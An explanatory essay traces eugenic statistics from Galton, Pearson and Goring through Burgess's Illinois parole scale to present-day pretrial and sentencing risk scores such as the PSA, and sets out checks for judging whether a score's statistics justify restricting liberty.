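# Eugenic statistics as a precedent for risk scores in bail and sentencing: how to judge whether a score's statistics are legitimate

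## What eugenic statistics was, and what a risk score is

Eugenics was a programme for improving a population by controlling who has children or who may immigrate. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883, and he and the mathematician Karl Pearson developed much of the statistics of correlation while arguing for it. Eugenicists then used their statistics to argue for policies on breeding, immigration and crime. A risk score is a number or category, computed from facts about a person, that estimates the chance of a later event such as rearrest or a missed court date. American courts consult risk scores when they decide whom to detain before trial and what sentences to impose.

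Eugenic statistics and risk scores use broadly similar methods. Someone measures a group of people, works out which facts about them go together, and uses the pattern to decide how the state should treat one person. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) also trace risk scores back to eugenic statistics through the parole scale that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built in Illinois in the 1920s.

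### From the bell curve to correlation

Galton started from the bell curve. Suppose everyone in a crowd keeps flipping a coin to decide whether to step forward or back. After many flips, most people stand near the middle, with a few far out on either side. The Belgian social scientist Adolphe Quetelet found the same shape in people's heights and chest sizes in the 1840s, and Galton used it as a scale for grading people. He could place anyone a number of grades above or below the average, even for a quality nobody had measured. According to Aubrey Clayton's Nautilus essay *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, in 1869 Galton counted famous men who had famous relatives, imagined a separate curve for each race, and placed the average Black person some two grades below the average white one. He had hardly any measurements of intelligence to support these grades, and the curve could not supply them.

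Plants were easier to study, so in the 1870s Galton sorted sweet-pea seeds into seven sizes and sent sets of them to friends around Britain, who planted them and returned the harvest. The results appear in his 1886 paper, *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. Parent seeds 21 hundredths of an inch across produced seeds averaging 17.5 hundredths, while parent seeds of 15 hundredths produced seeds averaging 15.3. A difference of six hundredths between the parents shrank to about two hundredths between their offspring. Galton called this shrinkage regression.

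Galton wanted the peas only for what they might reveal about human heredity, and he eventually got human data by offering prizes for family records. These gave him the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Parents who averaged three inches above the population average had children about two inches above it. He then read the same table in the other direction and found that men three inches above average had parents who averaged only one inch above. Children's heights don't influence their parents' heights, but a regression can still estimate one from the other because it only describes how the values in a table are associated.

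Regression seemed to be a problem for eugenicists, because if the children of exceptional parents drift back towards the average, it is hard to see how anyone could breed a better stock. According to Stevenson and Cox, Pearson answered that the drift happened in a single generation, so a breeder who kept selecting the heaviest seeds could shift the whole stock within a few generations. His theory of heredity was wrong in some basic respects, but the mathematics he built for it survived. Scholars still dispute how far eugenics shaped that mathematics.

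Galton presented the general idea to the Royal Society in December 1888, in a paper called *Correlations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data*. He had measurements of 350 men. He took each one as a deviation from the middle value and divided it by the spread of that kind of measurement, so that forearms and heights could be compared on the same scale. He could then use a single number, r, to estimate either of two measurements from the other. For forearm and height, r was 0.8, so men whose forearms were two of these units longer than average would be, on average, 1.6 units taller than average. For head length and height, it was 0.35. Galton attributed correlation to causes that influence both measurements, and thought it was closer when these shared causes made up a larger share of the total.

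Pearson gave the coefficient its modern formula in 1896:

r = the average, over all pairs, of (deviation of x ÷ standard deviation of x) × (deviation of y ÷ standard deviation of y)

The correlation coefficient runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities vary together along a straight line. A coefficient of 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

### What the coefficient leaves open

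Galton's paper also gives the formula for how much uncertainty about one value remains once the other is known. The remaining spread is √(1 - r²) of the original. At r = 0.5 that is √0.75, or 0.87, so knowing one value narrows the spread of the other by only about 13 per cent. At r = 0.8 the reduction is 40 per cent, and at r = 0.35 it is 6 per cent, which is negligible for most purposes.

In his own family records, half of the whole population stood within 1.7 inches of the average height. Among children whose parents were of similar height, half stood within 1.5 inches of *their* average. Knowing the parents' height therefore reduced the forecast's typical error only from 1.7 inches to 1.5. (The two slopes, 2/3 and 1/3, imply a correlation of about 0.47.) Yet the children's average height changed a lot with their parents' height, by two inches for every three. A correlation of this size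 can be real, and useful for describing groups, while helping little to predict the outcome for a particular person.

The coefficient also doesn't show why two things go together. One may influence the other, or a third factor, called a confounder, may influence both, and r can be the same in either case.

Galton saw that a group's average might be a poor forecast for an individual. In a 1907 lecture, included in *Essays in eugenics*, he imagined the children of a class of "degenerate" parents and the average harm that each child does to the community. If the children differed little from that average, he argued, the forecast would be precise and would justify drastic measures against the propagation of the class. If they differed a lot, society might accept the risk, much as it prefers to let the guilty escape rather than punish an innocent person. But he added that natural selection does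 not work by that sentiment, and that it is "dangerous to yield far to it". Galton was right to ask how much the children would differ, but he gave no figure and said that finding one would take masses of data that still had to be collected.

### The laboratory at University College London

By then he had an institution to do the collecting. UCL Archives' *Galton Laboratory Records* date it to 1904, when Galton set up a Eugenics Record Office at 88 Gower Street and paid £500 a year for a research fellowship. According to Times Higher Education, Pearson recalled that the committee that wrote the job description spent most of its meeting defining "National Eugenics". It settled on the study of whatever a society can control that might "improve or impair the racial qualities" of future generations, physically or mentally. Pearson took over the office in 1906, and it became the Galton Laboratory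 in 1907.

Galton died in 1911 and left the residue of his estate to found a chair of eugenics, which he wanted Pearson to fill. Pearson combined the Galton Laboratory with his own Biometric Laboratory in a Department of Applied Statistics. Statistics and eugenics stayed in one department under Pearson for 22 years, until he retired in 1933 and the university separated them.

### One defendant, from arrest to decision

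In a present-day example, a 22-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court hearing last year. He has never served a jail or prison sentence, and nothing in his record involves violence. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool common in the United States.

The PSA uses nine inputs about age, the current charge, criminal record and past court attendance. *How the PSA Works*, from the tool's publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists the three outcomes the PSA estimates: a missed court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The PSA assigns points to each input according to how strongly it was associated with the outcome in past cases. Using the points in *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers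 (NACDL), the man's totals are as follows.

| Fact about the man | Missed hearing | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Raw total | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The formula in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) converts these totals to scales from 1 to 6. Four points for missed hearings become a 4, seven points for new arrest become a 5, and two points are too few for a violence flag. Five of the seven points for new arrest are for his age and for a charge on which no court has convicted him.

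Software does this arithmetic because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand. The same rules require the report to show his result on every factor and to keep the three scores separate. Court staff then look up the scores in a release conditions matrix, a grid that matches scores to conditions such as supervision. Each locality writes its own matrix, so the same pair of scores, a 4 and a 5, can lead to different conditions in different places. The judge finally weighs the scores along with everything else about the case and is free to depart from them.

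A score of 5 is not itself a probability. Finding the probability takes a validation study, which tests the score on people whose cases were not used to build it. The PSA's designers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested it on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico, all involving people the courts had released. In the lowest category for new criminal activity, 92 per cent got through the pretrial period without a new arrest or charge, compared with about 60 per cent in the highest. So even in the highest-risk category, most people did not commit a new offence during that period, at least as far as the records show.

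Stevenson and Cox give the example of a "high risk" label that corresponds to a 45 per cent chance of arrest within a year. Even if that probability were exact, it would not show whether the risk comes from a lasting trait of the person or from the situation the person is in.

Many of the tools in use are short points scales like the PSA, and anyone can redo a sum like the shoplifter's by hand. Others come from machine learning. A program searches past cases for combinations of facts that are associated with the outcome and produces an estimated probability, and the designers choose the cut-offs that turn it into "low", "medium" or "high". A machine-learned model may involve thousands of steps, too many to check by hand.

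In sentencing, the judge usually receives the score in a probation officer's report. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) recounts the best-known challenge to this practice, *State v. Loomis* (2016). Loomis argued that including a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, in his report violated his rights to due process and to an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him.

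### How widely courts use scores

Stevenson and Cox report that more than 1,000 counties use risk assessment for bail and pretrial detention, and that at least 27 states use it for sentencing. Their bail figure draws on a survey by the Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice. One of the survey's pages, *Where are PRAI being used*, counts 11 entire states and 178 further counties that rely on common national tools.

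APPR's *Implementing the PSA* has a more recent list, for the PSA alone. As of July 2026, it named four states that use the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and another 148 counties and cities. Three of those counties, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota, started using it in 2026. Greene and colleagues put the number of risk assessment tools worldwide at more than 200.

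### Measuring how good a score is

Arguments about risk scores depend on a few measures that are easy to confuse. One invented group of 1,000 released defendants is enough to define them all.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Low risk | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group to whom the event happens, here 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of people labelled high risk to whom the event happens, here 80 of 200, or 40 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of people labelled high risk among those to whom the event does not happen, here 120 of 800, or 15 per cent.

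The same 120 people can therefore sound like a small problem or a large one, because they are 15 per cent of everyone who stayed free of arrest and 60 per cent of everyone labelled high-risk. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one also needs the other.

A score is *calibrated* if, among people with the same score, the event happens about as often as the score implies. If the county had announced 40 per cent for "high" and 15 per cent for "low", this score would be perfectly calibrated, since the event happened to 80 of the 200 people scored "high" and 120 of the 800 scored "low".

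The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. In the invented group, the rearrested person has the higher label in 34 per cent of such pairs, the lower label in 9 per cent, and the same label in 57 per cent, which gives an AUC of about 0.63. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Real tools often have similar AUCs to the invented one. Severson and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.64 in New Mexico's largest county for both missed hearings and new criminal activity, 0.57 for the violence flag, and between 0.67 and 0.70 in Kentucky.

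### What would make a score legitimate

None of these measures is enough to decide whether a court should act on a score. A tool can rank people well by their chance of arrest when the court cares about their chance of committing a crime. Here, *statistical legitimacy* means what justifies using a statistical result to guide a decision that restricts someone's liberty.

Pearson thought he had that entitlement, and he thought it came from impartial counting. In 1925 he introduced a study of Jewish immigrant children, which concluded that Britain should admit only "superior stocks", by declaring that his laboratory had "no axes to grind". A court that trusts a score because a formula produced it is leaning on much the same assurance. How much weight the parallel can bear depends on what kind of precedent the eugenic history is, and anyone who wants to use it has to decide that before turning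 to the score itself. The checks on the score then go in this order, because a failure at one can make the later ones pointless:

1. What the outcome records. The shoplifter's 5 is about arrests, and an arrest depends on the police as well as on him.
2. Whether the data speak for the person being judged, given who was in them and how loosely a group's average fits any one member.
3. Whether another summary of the same data would change the verdict, as 15 per cent and 60 per cent might.
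4. Whether anyone is reading a correlation as a cause, for instance by treating his points as a measure of his character.
5. What happens when a court acts on the score. If the judge detains him, nobody will ever learn whether he would have come back for his hearing.
6. Who can inspect the score, and who has the power to stop its use.

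## Decide what kind of precedent the history is

People who call risk scores a continuation of eugenics may be making either of two claims. The first, about descent, is that the people who built the first scores held eugenic beliefs and built them to serve eugenic ends. The second, about resemblance, is that a court that relies on a score reasons much as a eugenicist did. Either claim could be true without the other, since a programmer who has never heard of Galton could repeat his mistakes, and a tool descended from eugenic work could have lost everything objectionable in it. Archives can largely settle the question of descent, but judging resemblance requires examining the score itself and what the court does with it.

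### The case for descent

Stevenson and Cox make the fullest case that risk scores descend from eugenics. They begin with *eugenic criminology*, the view that crime comes mainly from people with inborn defects whom the state should identify and confine. Its supporters continued to believe in a separate criminal kind of person even as they changed their minds about the defect. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian physician, thought he could recognise born criminals by their jug ears and sloping foreheads. By the 1910s, American criminologists looked instead for low scores on the new intelligence tests. Then some researchers argued that prisoners did no worse on these tests than army recruits, and psychiatrists such as Bernard Glueck turned to "psychopathy", which they recognised chiefly by a tendency to commit crimes.

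The *indeterminate sentence* gave this belief a legal use. The judge set only a wide range, often with a maximum of ten or twenty years, and a parole board released the prisoner when it thought he had reformed. Prison administrators had invented it in the Australian convict colonies as a reward for hard work, many decades before Lombroso wrote, but it also suited anyone who wanted to keep some prisoners for good. Zebulon Brockway, who introduced it in the United States, boasted that his reformatory could reform 80 per cent of its inmates, and he explained the failures by calling them physical degenerates. In 1913 Hastings Hart, an official of the Russell Sage Foundation, proposed that prisons move their "feeble-minded" inmates into permanent colonies, partly so that they would have no children. A parole board that thought this way had no method for telling which prisoners could reform and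 which could not.

Hart's son Hornell suggested a parole score in 1923. Sam Warner, a professor in Oregon, had just compared men who succeeded on parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who failed, and he concluded that none of the 60-odd facts in their files would help the parole board. Hornell Hart replied that Warner had not tested which differences were statistically significant, and that the board could halve parole violations by giving each prisoner a "prognostic score". In his example, a prisoner named Will Smith has 21 points, and 80 per cent of past prisoners with about 21 points violated their parole. He never built such a score. He shared his father's eugenic beliefs, and wrote that when criminals and people with weak minds or diseases had children, those children would "dilute and poison the race".

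According to the law professor Bernard Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003), the same events were part of a wider effort by American jurists of the early twentieth century to fit the punishment to the person, which required data on which treatments worked for which people. A group of these jurists that met in Chicago in 1909 listed heredity among the things to study, along with temperament, early surroundings and present home. Harcourt argues that prediction was central to this movement from the start, and that boards relied on personal judgement mainly because they could not afford anything else.

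Illinois fits his account. In the mid-1920s the state had more than 7,000 prisoners, and a parole supervisor and three assistants who spent two or three minutes with each prisoner they managed to see. In 1926 prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles. The state asked a group of academics, including the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, to study the system. A score that adds up recorded facts is quicker to produce than a proper interview and harder to sell than an official's favour, so Illinois would have had good reasons unrelated to heredity for wanting one.

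### How Burgess's scale produced a score

According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Burgess started with the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons.

1. He sorted the men by 21 factors, such as type of offence or nationality, and divided each factor into subclasses.
2. For each subclass he worked out what share of the men had violated parole.
3. He gave a man one point for every subclass he belonged to whose violation rate was below the overall rate.
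4. He added up each man's points, grouped the men by their totals, and worked out the violation rate in each group.

A high total was therefore good, the reverse of the PSA. These are his results for the 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet.

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
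| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

A parole board could look up a new applicant's total in this table and read off a violation rate. Overall, 285 of the 1,000 men, or 28.5 per cent, violated their parole. A subclass with a rate of 28 per cent would earn a man the same point as one with a rate of 5 per cent, because both rates were below the average. Critics objected to this almost immediately.

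The table's figures give an AUC of about 0.79, higher than any that Severson and colleagues cite for the PSA. But Burgess tested the scale on the same men whose records he had used to choose which facts earned points, so any fact that happened to go with success in this group improved the scale's results.

The table was also less useful for decisions than its AUC suggests. A board that predicted success for all 1,000 men would have been wrong 285 times. Using the table to predict failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer would have reduced the errors to 243, an improvement of about 15 per cent. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made this comparison for 22 published tables in 1949 and found an average improvement of 16 per cent. Most men had totals at which the violation rate was too close to the average to change the prediction.

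Some of the 21 factors, such as age, type of offence, criminal record and work record, would look normal in a present-day tool. Burgess also counted some that would not: race or nationality, "mental age" on an intelligence test, a psychiatrist's view of the man's personality, and his "social type", which might be "ne'er-do-well", "gangster" or "hobo". He counted the man's neighbourhood too, and his private notes list "negro neighborhoods" as a category. Labels like "hobo" depended on who read the file. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, coded the same Minnesota files twice to see whether he would assign the same social type both times.

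Nearly all of these facts were fixed by the time of sentencing. The only one that showed how a man had behaved since then was his punishment record in prison. Stevenson and Cox conclude that the scale can't have measured reform, which was supposed to be the whole point of parole, and that it ranked men by a fixed criminal propensity. They are right about reform, but a fact that was fixed by sentencing isn't necessarily inborn. A man's work record or old neighbourhood may reflect his circumstances as much as the man himself.

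Illinois began using the scale in 1933. According to Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, the state hired sociologists to apply it to every man in the state penitentiary who came before the parole board. Versions of it stayed in use for decades, and in 1955 Illinois was still the only state with such a system.

### Black marks, hunches and weights

Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, made a version for younger prisoners. *Success or Failure on Parole Can be Predicted* (1931) used the records of 3,000 youths paroled from the Illinois State Reformatory. Tibbitts ignored any subclass whose violation rate was within five percentage points of the average, which kept trivial differences from counting. He called the remaining good signs "white marks" and the bad ones "black marks". Being Black was a black mark, and so was coming from or returning to a Black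 neighbourhood, so a Black youth returning to a Black neighbourhood could get two black marks for what was largely one fact.

Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, thought the files left out what mattered most. He worked with Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence for a notorious murder, and asked prisoners for their hunches about how 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. Leopold and his accomplice Richard Loeb also supplied a list of warning signs. One was stupidity, which they proposed to judge against the average intelligence of the man's race. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches for 110 of the 150 men. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's scores, and neither predicted much better than the overall violation rate.

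At Harvard, Eleanor Glueck and her husband Sheldon traced 500 men released from the Massachusetts Reformatory. Their prediction table used six factors: three about the offence and criminal record, two about work habits and one about mental abnormality. They weighted each factor by how well it separated successes from failures, much as the PSA's designers did later. They left out race, but they were far more open than Burgess about their eugenic views. They recommended sterilising or confining delinquent women to prevent "irresponsible breeding", and they wanted a tribunal of psychiatrists and other experts with the power to hold dangerous people for life. They also said they had "no criminologic axes to grind", nearly the same claim Pearson had made for his laboratory in 1925.

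The authors' beliefs would have misled anyone trying to guess which of these scores used race. The most openly eugenic authors used a short list of inputs that did not include race, while sociologists from a school known for blaming crime on city life brought race into the Illinois scores.

### How well the descent claim holds up

Burgess is the hard case because his scale is the one a state used. Stevenson and Cox point out that he belonged to the American Eugenics Society and sat on the board of its journal, but the membership list they cite dates from 1956, 28 years after he published the scale. His 1924 textbook, written with Robert Park, is better evidence. In it, they praised the eugenicist Charles Davenport and reprinted a passage in which Davenport suggests segregating "defectives" for a generation so that they could not reproduce.

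Burgess, however, became known for explaining crime through poverty, high turnover of residents and friction between ethnic groups in certain zones of the city. Stevenson and Cox reply that in the 1920s people moved freely between biological and environmental explanations, and often supported the same reforms. That seems right, so a Chicago sociologist could also have been a eugenicist, but it doesn't show that eugenics shaped the scale. Stevenson and Cox describe the influence as a "shared space of meaning", and since most educated Americans of the time shared it, almost anything they made could count as its product. The scale's inputs are firmer evidence, because somebody had to choose to include race and mental age.

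The mathematical link to eugenics is even weaker. Burgess's scale uses only percentages and addition, not the correlation coefficient, regression or the bell curve. Burgess was not mainly a statistician, and in 1927 he sat in on a colleague's statistics course to brush up. Technically, his method is probably closest to the work of life insurance statisticians, to which Schuessler compares it. They tabulate past deaths at each age to estimate the risk for new customers.

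Correlation came later, as a way to check the scales. Vold used a coefficient Pearson had devised for categorical data to rank his factors by how closely each was associated with the outcome. He also compared simple point totals with weighted ones for 1,192 Minnesota parolees and found that the two methods put the men in nearly the same order (r = 0.92). A present-day tool that uses regression owes its mathematics to Galton and Pearson, but so does much medical research. Pearson's own work in criminology was helping Charles Goring with his study of English convicts.

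Burgess, then, took mostly a task and a vocabulary from eugenic criminology. The task was to sort prisoners into those who could go home and those who should stay, and the vocabulary included terms such as "mental age". He got both from American prisons and American criminology. Galton and Pearson are better understood as a separate case of using group statistics to decide what the state should do with individuals. Their work bears on today's scores only if the reasoning behind the scores is like theirs.

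Today's risk scores also owe less to Burgess than their lineage would suggest. From 1975 onwards, nearly every state cut back or abandoned indeterminate sentencing, the system for which he had built his scale. Harcourt finds that over the century the statistical tools used fewer and fewer factors, and that most ended up concentrating on the offence and the person's criminal record. The change was slow, and according to Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, a California score of the 1970s still used race as one of only four factors. The PSA's designers derived its points from their own pretrial cases, not from Burgess's Illinois parolees of the 1920s. The method has survived better than the factors and data, since court staff still add up points and look up what happened to earlier people with the same total.

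### Why a bad origin is not enough

Even if the scores' descent from eugenic statistics were beyond dispute, it wouldn't show that a court should stop using them. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without asking whether it is true, is called the *genetic fallacy* ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes). Galton measured forearms because he was interested in human heredity, but the correlation between forearm length and height in his data is still 0.8.

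Stevenson and Cox agree, and say that "tainted origins" do not automatically condemn the tools in use today. A county could use the same score to decide who gets help with housing or a ride to court, which would have little in common with a penal colony. Stevenson and Cox worry about a way of thinking about crime that can exist with or without an algorithm. A judge with no score can still decide that a defendant is the criminal type and lock him up.

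It is the same fallacy in reverse to call a score sound because it began with good intentions or uses a modern dataset. Tibbitts co-wrote a report on organised crime in Chicago that took care not to claim that ethnic differences in crime were inherited, but a Black youth in the reformatory still got a mark against him.

The history can still help someone decide what to check in a score. Race entered the Illinois scores openly and also through neighbourhood, so an input about neighbourhood deserves close scrutiny today. Burgess tested his scale on the same men he had used to build it, so a reviewer has reason to ask which people a vendor used to measure its score's accuracy. Both checks would be just as useful if every early designer had opposed eugenics.

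### Where today's scores are alike and where they differ

Eugenic criminology and risk scores are most alike in their purpose. Eugenic criminologists wanted to confine people for what they might do, and courts now do this on a large scale. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987) the Supreme Court allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants before trial as a "carefully limited exception" to the rule that the state imprisons people only after convicting them. Stevenson and Cox put pretrial detainees at about 20 per cent of everyone behind bars in the United States. A judge who detains the shoplifter because of his score of 5 for new arrest is confining him for a crime he may never commit.

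Sentencing resembles the work of the old parole boards even more closely, because a score can affect how long someone spends in prison. Collins's *Punishing Risk* (2018) calls this an "off-label" use. The tools' creators warn that they did not design them for deciding whether or how long to imprison someone. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, still recommends using them for that purpose.

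The form of the inference hasn't changed either. Hornell Hart's 80 per cent described earlier prisoners with about as many points as Will Smith, just as the rate attached to the shoplifter's 5 describes earlier defendants who scored a 5. The promised benefits are similar too. Stevenson and Cox compare Hart's claim about halving parole violations with a 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Studies of courts that adopted scores have not found gains that large, perhaps partly because judges don't always follow the scores.

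Hastings Hart and the Gluecks wanted confinement to stop certain people from having children, and none of the PSA's three outcomes concerns reproduction. That difference is clear without further checking. The other differences exist on paper, but whether they hold for a particular score depends on facts about that score.

Race is not one of the PSA's nine inputs, which is a real break with Tibbitts. But Stevenson and Cox note that many of the inputs in current tools correlate strongly with race. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score built on arrests can reproduce that difference even if it doesn't use group membership as an input. The check on what the outcome records must account for unequal arrests, and comparing different summaries of the data will show whether the score's mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

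**Designers of today's risk scores don't claim that the risk is inherited.** They generally offer no theory of why their inputs predict the outcome, so users are free to supply their own. COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, has a section called "Family Criminality" that asks about the arrests and convictions of relatives. A parent's conviction might predict the outcome because of poverty or because police watch the family closely, but a judge could easily take it as a sign of an inherited tendency to crime. A separate check is needed for whether anyone is reading a cause into the score and treating a risk that comes from a person's situation as a trait.

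Validation is now routine, but the contrast with the past is less sharp than it sounds, because early researchers also tested their prediction tables, and the results were bad. In 1935 Barkev Sanders reported on a table he had built from 5,683 federal prisoners released over one year. When he applied it to 2,838 prisoners released in the following six months, violation rates no longer rose steadily from one score group to the next, but varied erratically. Michael Hakeem later checked a 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. The table predicted too many violations at every level, by about 13 per cent on average, because violation rates had fallen since the years it was based on.

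Ohlin found the same fault among 8,013 later parolees and devised a way to update the table every year with the latest results. So by the mid-1950s people in the field knew that a score could go out of date within a few years. Location matters too. A validation study of the PSA in New Mexico justifies some confidence in the score there, but not necessarily elsewhere. Anyone checking whether the data apply to the person being judged therefore has to ask how old the evidence is and whether it comes from a place similar to the court in question.

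**A defendant today can object to his score.** The Gluecks wanted their tribunal to be free of "the slow-moving cumbersome machinery of prosecution and trial", as they complained of it. A defendant today has a lawyer, a hearing and a right of appeal, and where the court uses the PSA, the report has to show his result on every factor. He can point out that somebody else missed the hearing listed on his record. It is much harder to argue that the court should not use the score at all, and Loomis lost when he tried. How well the right to object protects a defendant depends on what he can find out about the score and whether he can complain to anyone with the power to stop its use.

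## Check what the outcome records

The shoplifter's score of 5 is an estimate of his risk of arrest, but the judge wants to know whether he will commit another crime. An *outcome label* is the recorded event that a score is built to predict, here an arrest. The first check is to write down the label and what the decision is about, then work out how the two can differ.

A theft leads to an arrest only if someone notices it and calls the police, the police find a suspect, and an officer chooses an arrest over a warning. Police can also arrest a person who has done nothing.

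### Goring's convicts

This check would have undermined the main conclusion of Charles Goring's *The English Convict* (1913). *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957) calls the book the classic application of Pearson's methods to crime. Goring, a medical officer in English prisons, collected data on 96 traits in more than 3,000 convicts, working with other prison doctors and with help from Pearson and his staff.

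Goring first used the data to test Lombroso's idea that criminals have a recognisable body type. He compared men convicted of different kinds of crime on 37 physical traits. Only six of the correlations were above 0.15, and the average was 0.107, when chance alone would have produced about 0.075. Convicts other than fraudsters were shorter and lighter than the general population, which Goring thought was partly because weaker men found it harder to escape the police. He concluded that there was no physical criminal type, and he deserves credit for testing a popular theory and reporting that it failed.

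Galton had already had a similar disappointment when he combined portraits of many convicts into composite photographs, in which common features would stand out and individual ones would fade. He hoped that composites would reveal the typical face of a group. In a passage reprinted in *Statistical Prejudice*, a chapter on eugenics and immigration, he admitted that the convicts' composites had "no villainy written on them". Pearson later wrote that these negative results were "undoubtedly of value", and they were. But Galton still thought that the separate faces were "villainous enough". He knew that every man pictured was a convict, so his impression of their faces is weak evidence.

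Goring rejected the idea of a criminal face but kept the idea of an inborn tendency to crime. He called it the "criminal diathesis", from the medical word for a predisposition, and supposed that everyone had it to some degree. He couldn't measure it directly, so he inferred it from how often courts had convicted a man and how much of the time since his first conviction he had spent in prison. He described the diathesis as a potential for "committing, and being apprehended and convicted of crime".

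That definition combines committing crimes with getting caught, which a study of crime needs to keep apart. If clumsy men and careful men steal equally often but the police catch more of the clumsy ones, clumsiness will be correlated with Goring's diathesis. It will look like a cause of crime, even though it only makes men more likely to be caught. One of the critics' objections that Driver lists is that Goring examined why people go to prison but did not explain the criminal act itself.

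### The correlation with intelligence

The problem matters most for Goring's best-known result, a correlation of 0.6553 between criminality and "defective intelligence". According to Driver, the investigators classed each convict by impression as intelligent, slightly intelligent, mentally weak or imbecilic, although the Binet intelligence test was available.

To get the coefficient, Goring also needed figures for men outside prison. He estimated that courts would convict 7.2 per cent of all men at some point. He assumed that 10 per cent of convicts were mentally defective, which was about the share that the prisons classed that way. For everyone else he assumed 0.46 per cent, based on a Royal Commission's report. His assumptions give this table for 10,000 men.

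| | Defective | Not defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted at some time | 72 | 648 | 720 |
| Never convicted | 43 | 9,237 | 9,280 |
| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

On these figures, courts would convict 63 per cent of the men in the "defective" column and under 7 per cent of the others. Pearson's method for such tables assumes that intelligence and criminality each follow a bell curve, cut in two at some point, and estimates the correlation between them. The 0.6553 is therefore a correlation with an assumed scale of criminality that nobody had observed.

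A man of low intelligence might be more likely to steal, or he might be worse at hiding it. In a 1915 review of Goring's *The English Convict*, a psychologist at the Indiana Reformatory described such a man as both less able to resist temptation and "less able to conceal guilt". The table can't separate these two explanations. Goring nevertheless concluded that defective intelligence was the one vital mental factor in causing crime.

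Unequal detection probably can't explain the whole gap, because the police would have had to catch "defective" offenders at about ten times the rate of others. But the two rows of the table also use different standards of deficiency. If the prison doctors had applied the standard they used on convicts to the never-convicted, and had classed 2 per cent of them as defective instead of 0.46 per cent, the ratio between the two conviction rates would have fallen from nearly ten to about four. Unequal detection could then explain a much larger share of the remaining gap.

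Goring also used convictions to study families, and found correlations of about 0.60 between parents and sons and 0.45 between brothers. He wanted to know whether criminals inherited their tendencies or learned them at home. He reasoned that a father might teach his son to steal but was unlikely to teach him arson or sexual offences. The parental correlations for stealing, burglary and fraud ranged from 0.48 to 0.58, and those for property damage and sexual offences were 0.45 and 0.50. Because the difference was small, he attributed only 0.05 to 0.1 of the correlation to parental example and most of the rest to heredity.

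The comparison was ingenious, but it couldn't rule out a third possibility. A constable who knows that the father is a convict has a reason to suspect the son of almost anything. That suspicion would make fathers and sons resemble each other in convictions for every kind of crime, including those that nobody learns at home.

Goring used these correlations, which were based on who had been convicted, to argue for a policy. He thought education might weaken the tendency to crime, and that the state could reduce the opportunities for it by segregating and supervising "the unfit". But he thought the real cure was to regulate the reproduction of people with feeble-mindedness, epilepsy, insanity or "defective social instinct".

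### The critics who saw the problem

Some of Goring's contemporaries applied this check almost at once. White (1914), in *Charles Goring's "The English Convict"*, objected that "criminal" is a legal category that covers all sorts of people. A conviction records only that twelve jurymen thought the act fitted a statute. White, who ran the government's mental hospital in Washington, pointed out that one man steals because he is drunk, another because he has a brain disease and another because he has a mental defect.

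Augusta Bronner, a psychologist at Chicago's juvenile court, came closest to the present-day objection. *A Research on the Proportion of Mental Defectives among Delinquents* (Bronner, 1915) warned that such studies cover "only the caught offender" and miss people clever or lucky enough to escape. Studies of reformatories were worse, she argued, because courts gave probation to the more promising offenders and sent the rest to institutions. Low intelligence made a person more likely both to be caught and to be sent to an institution once caught.

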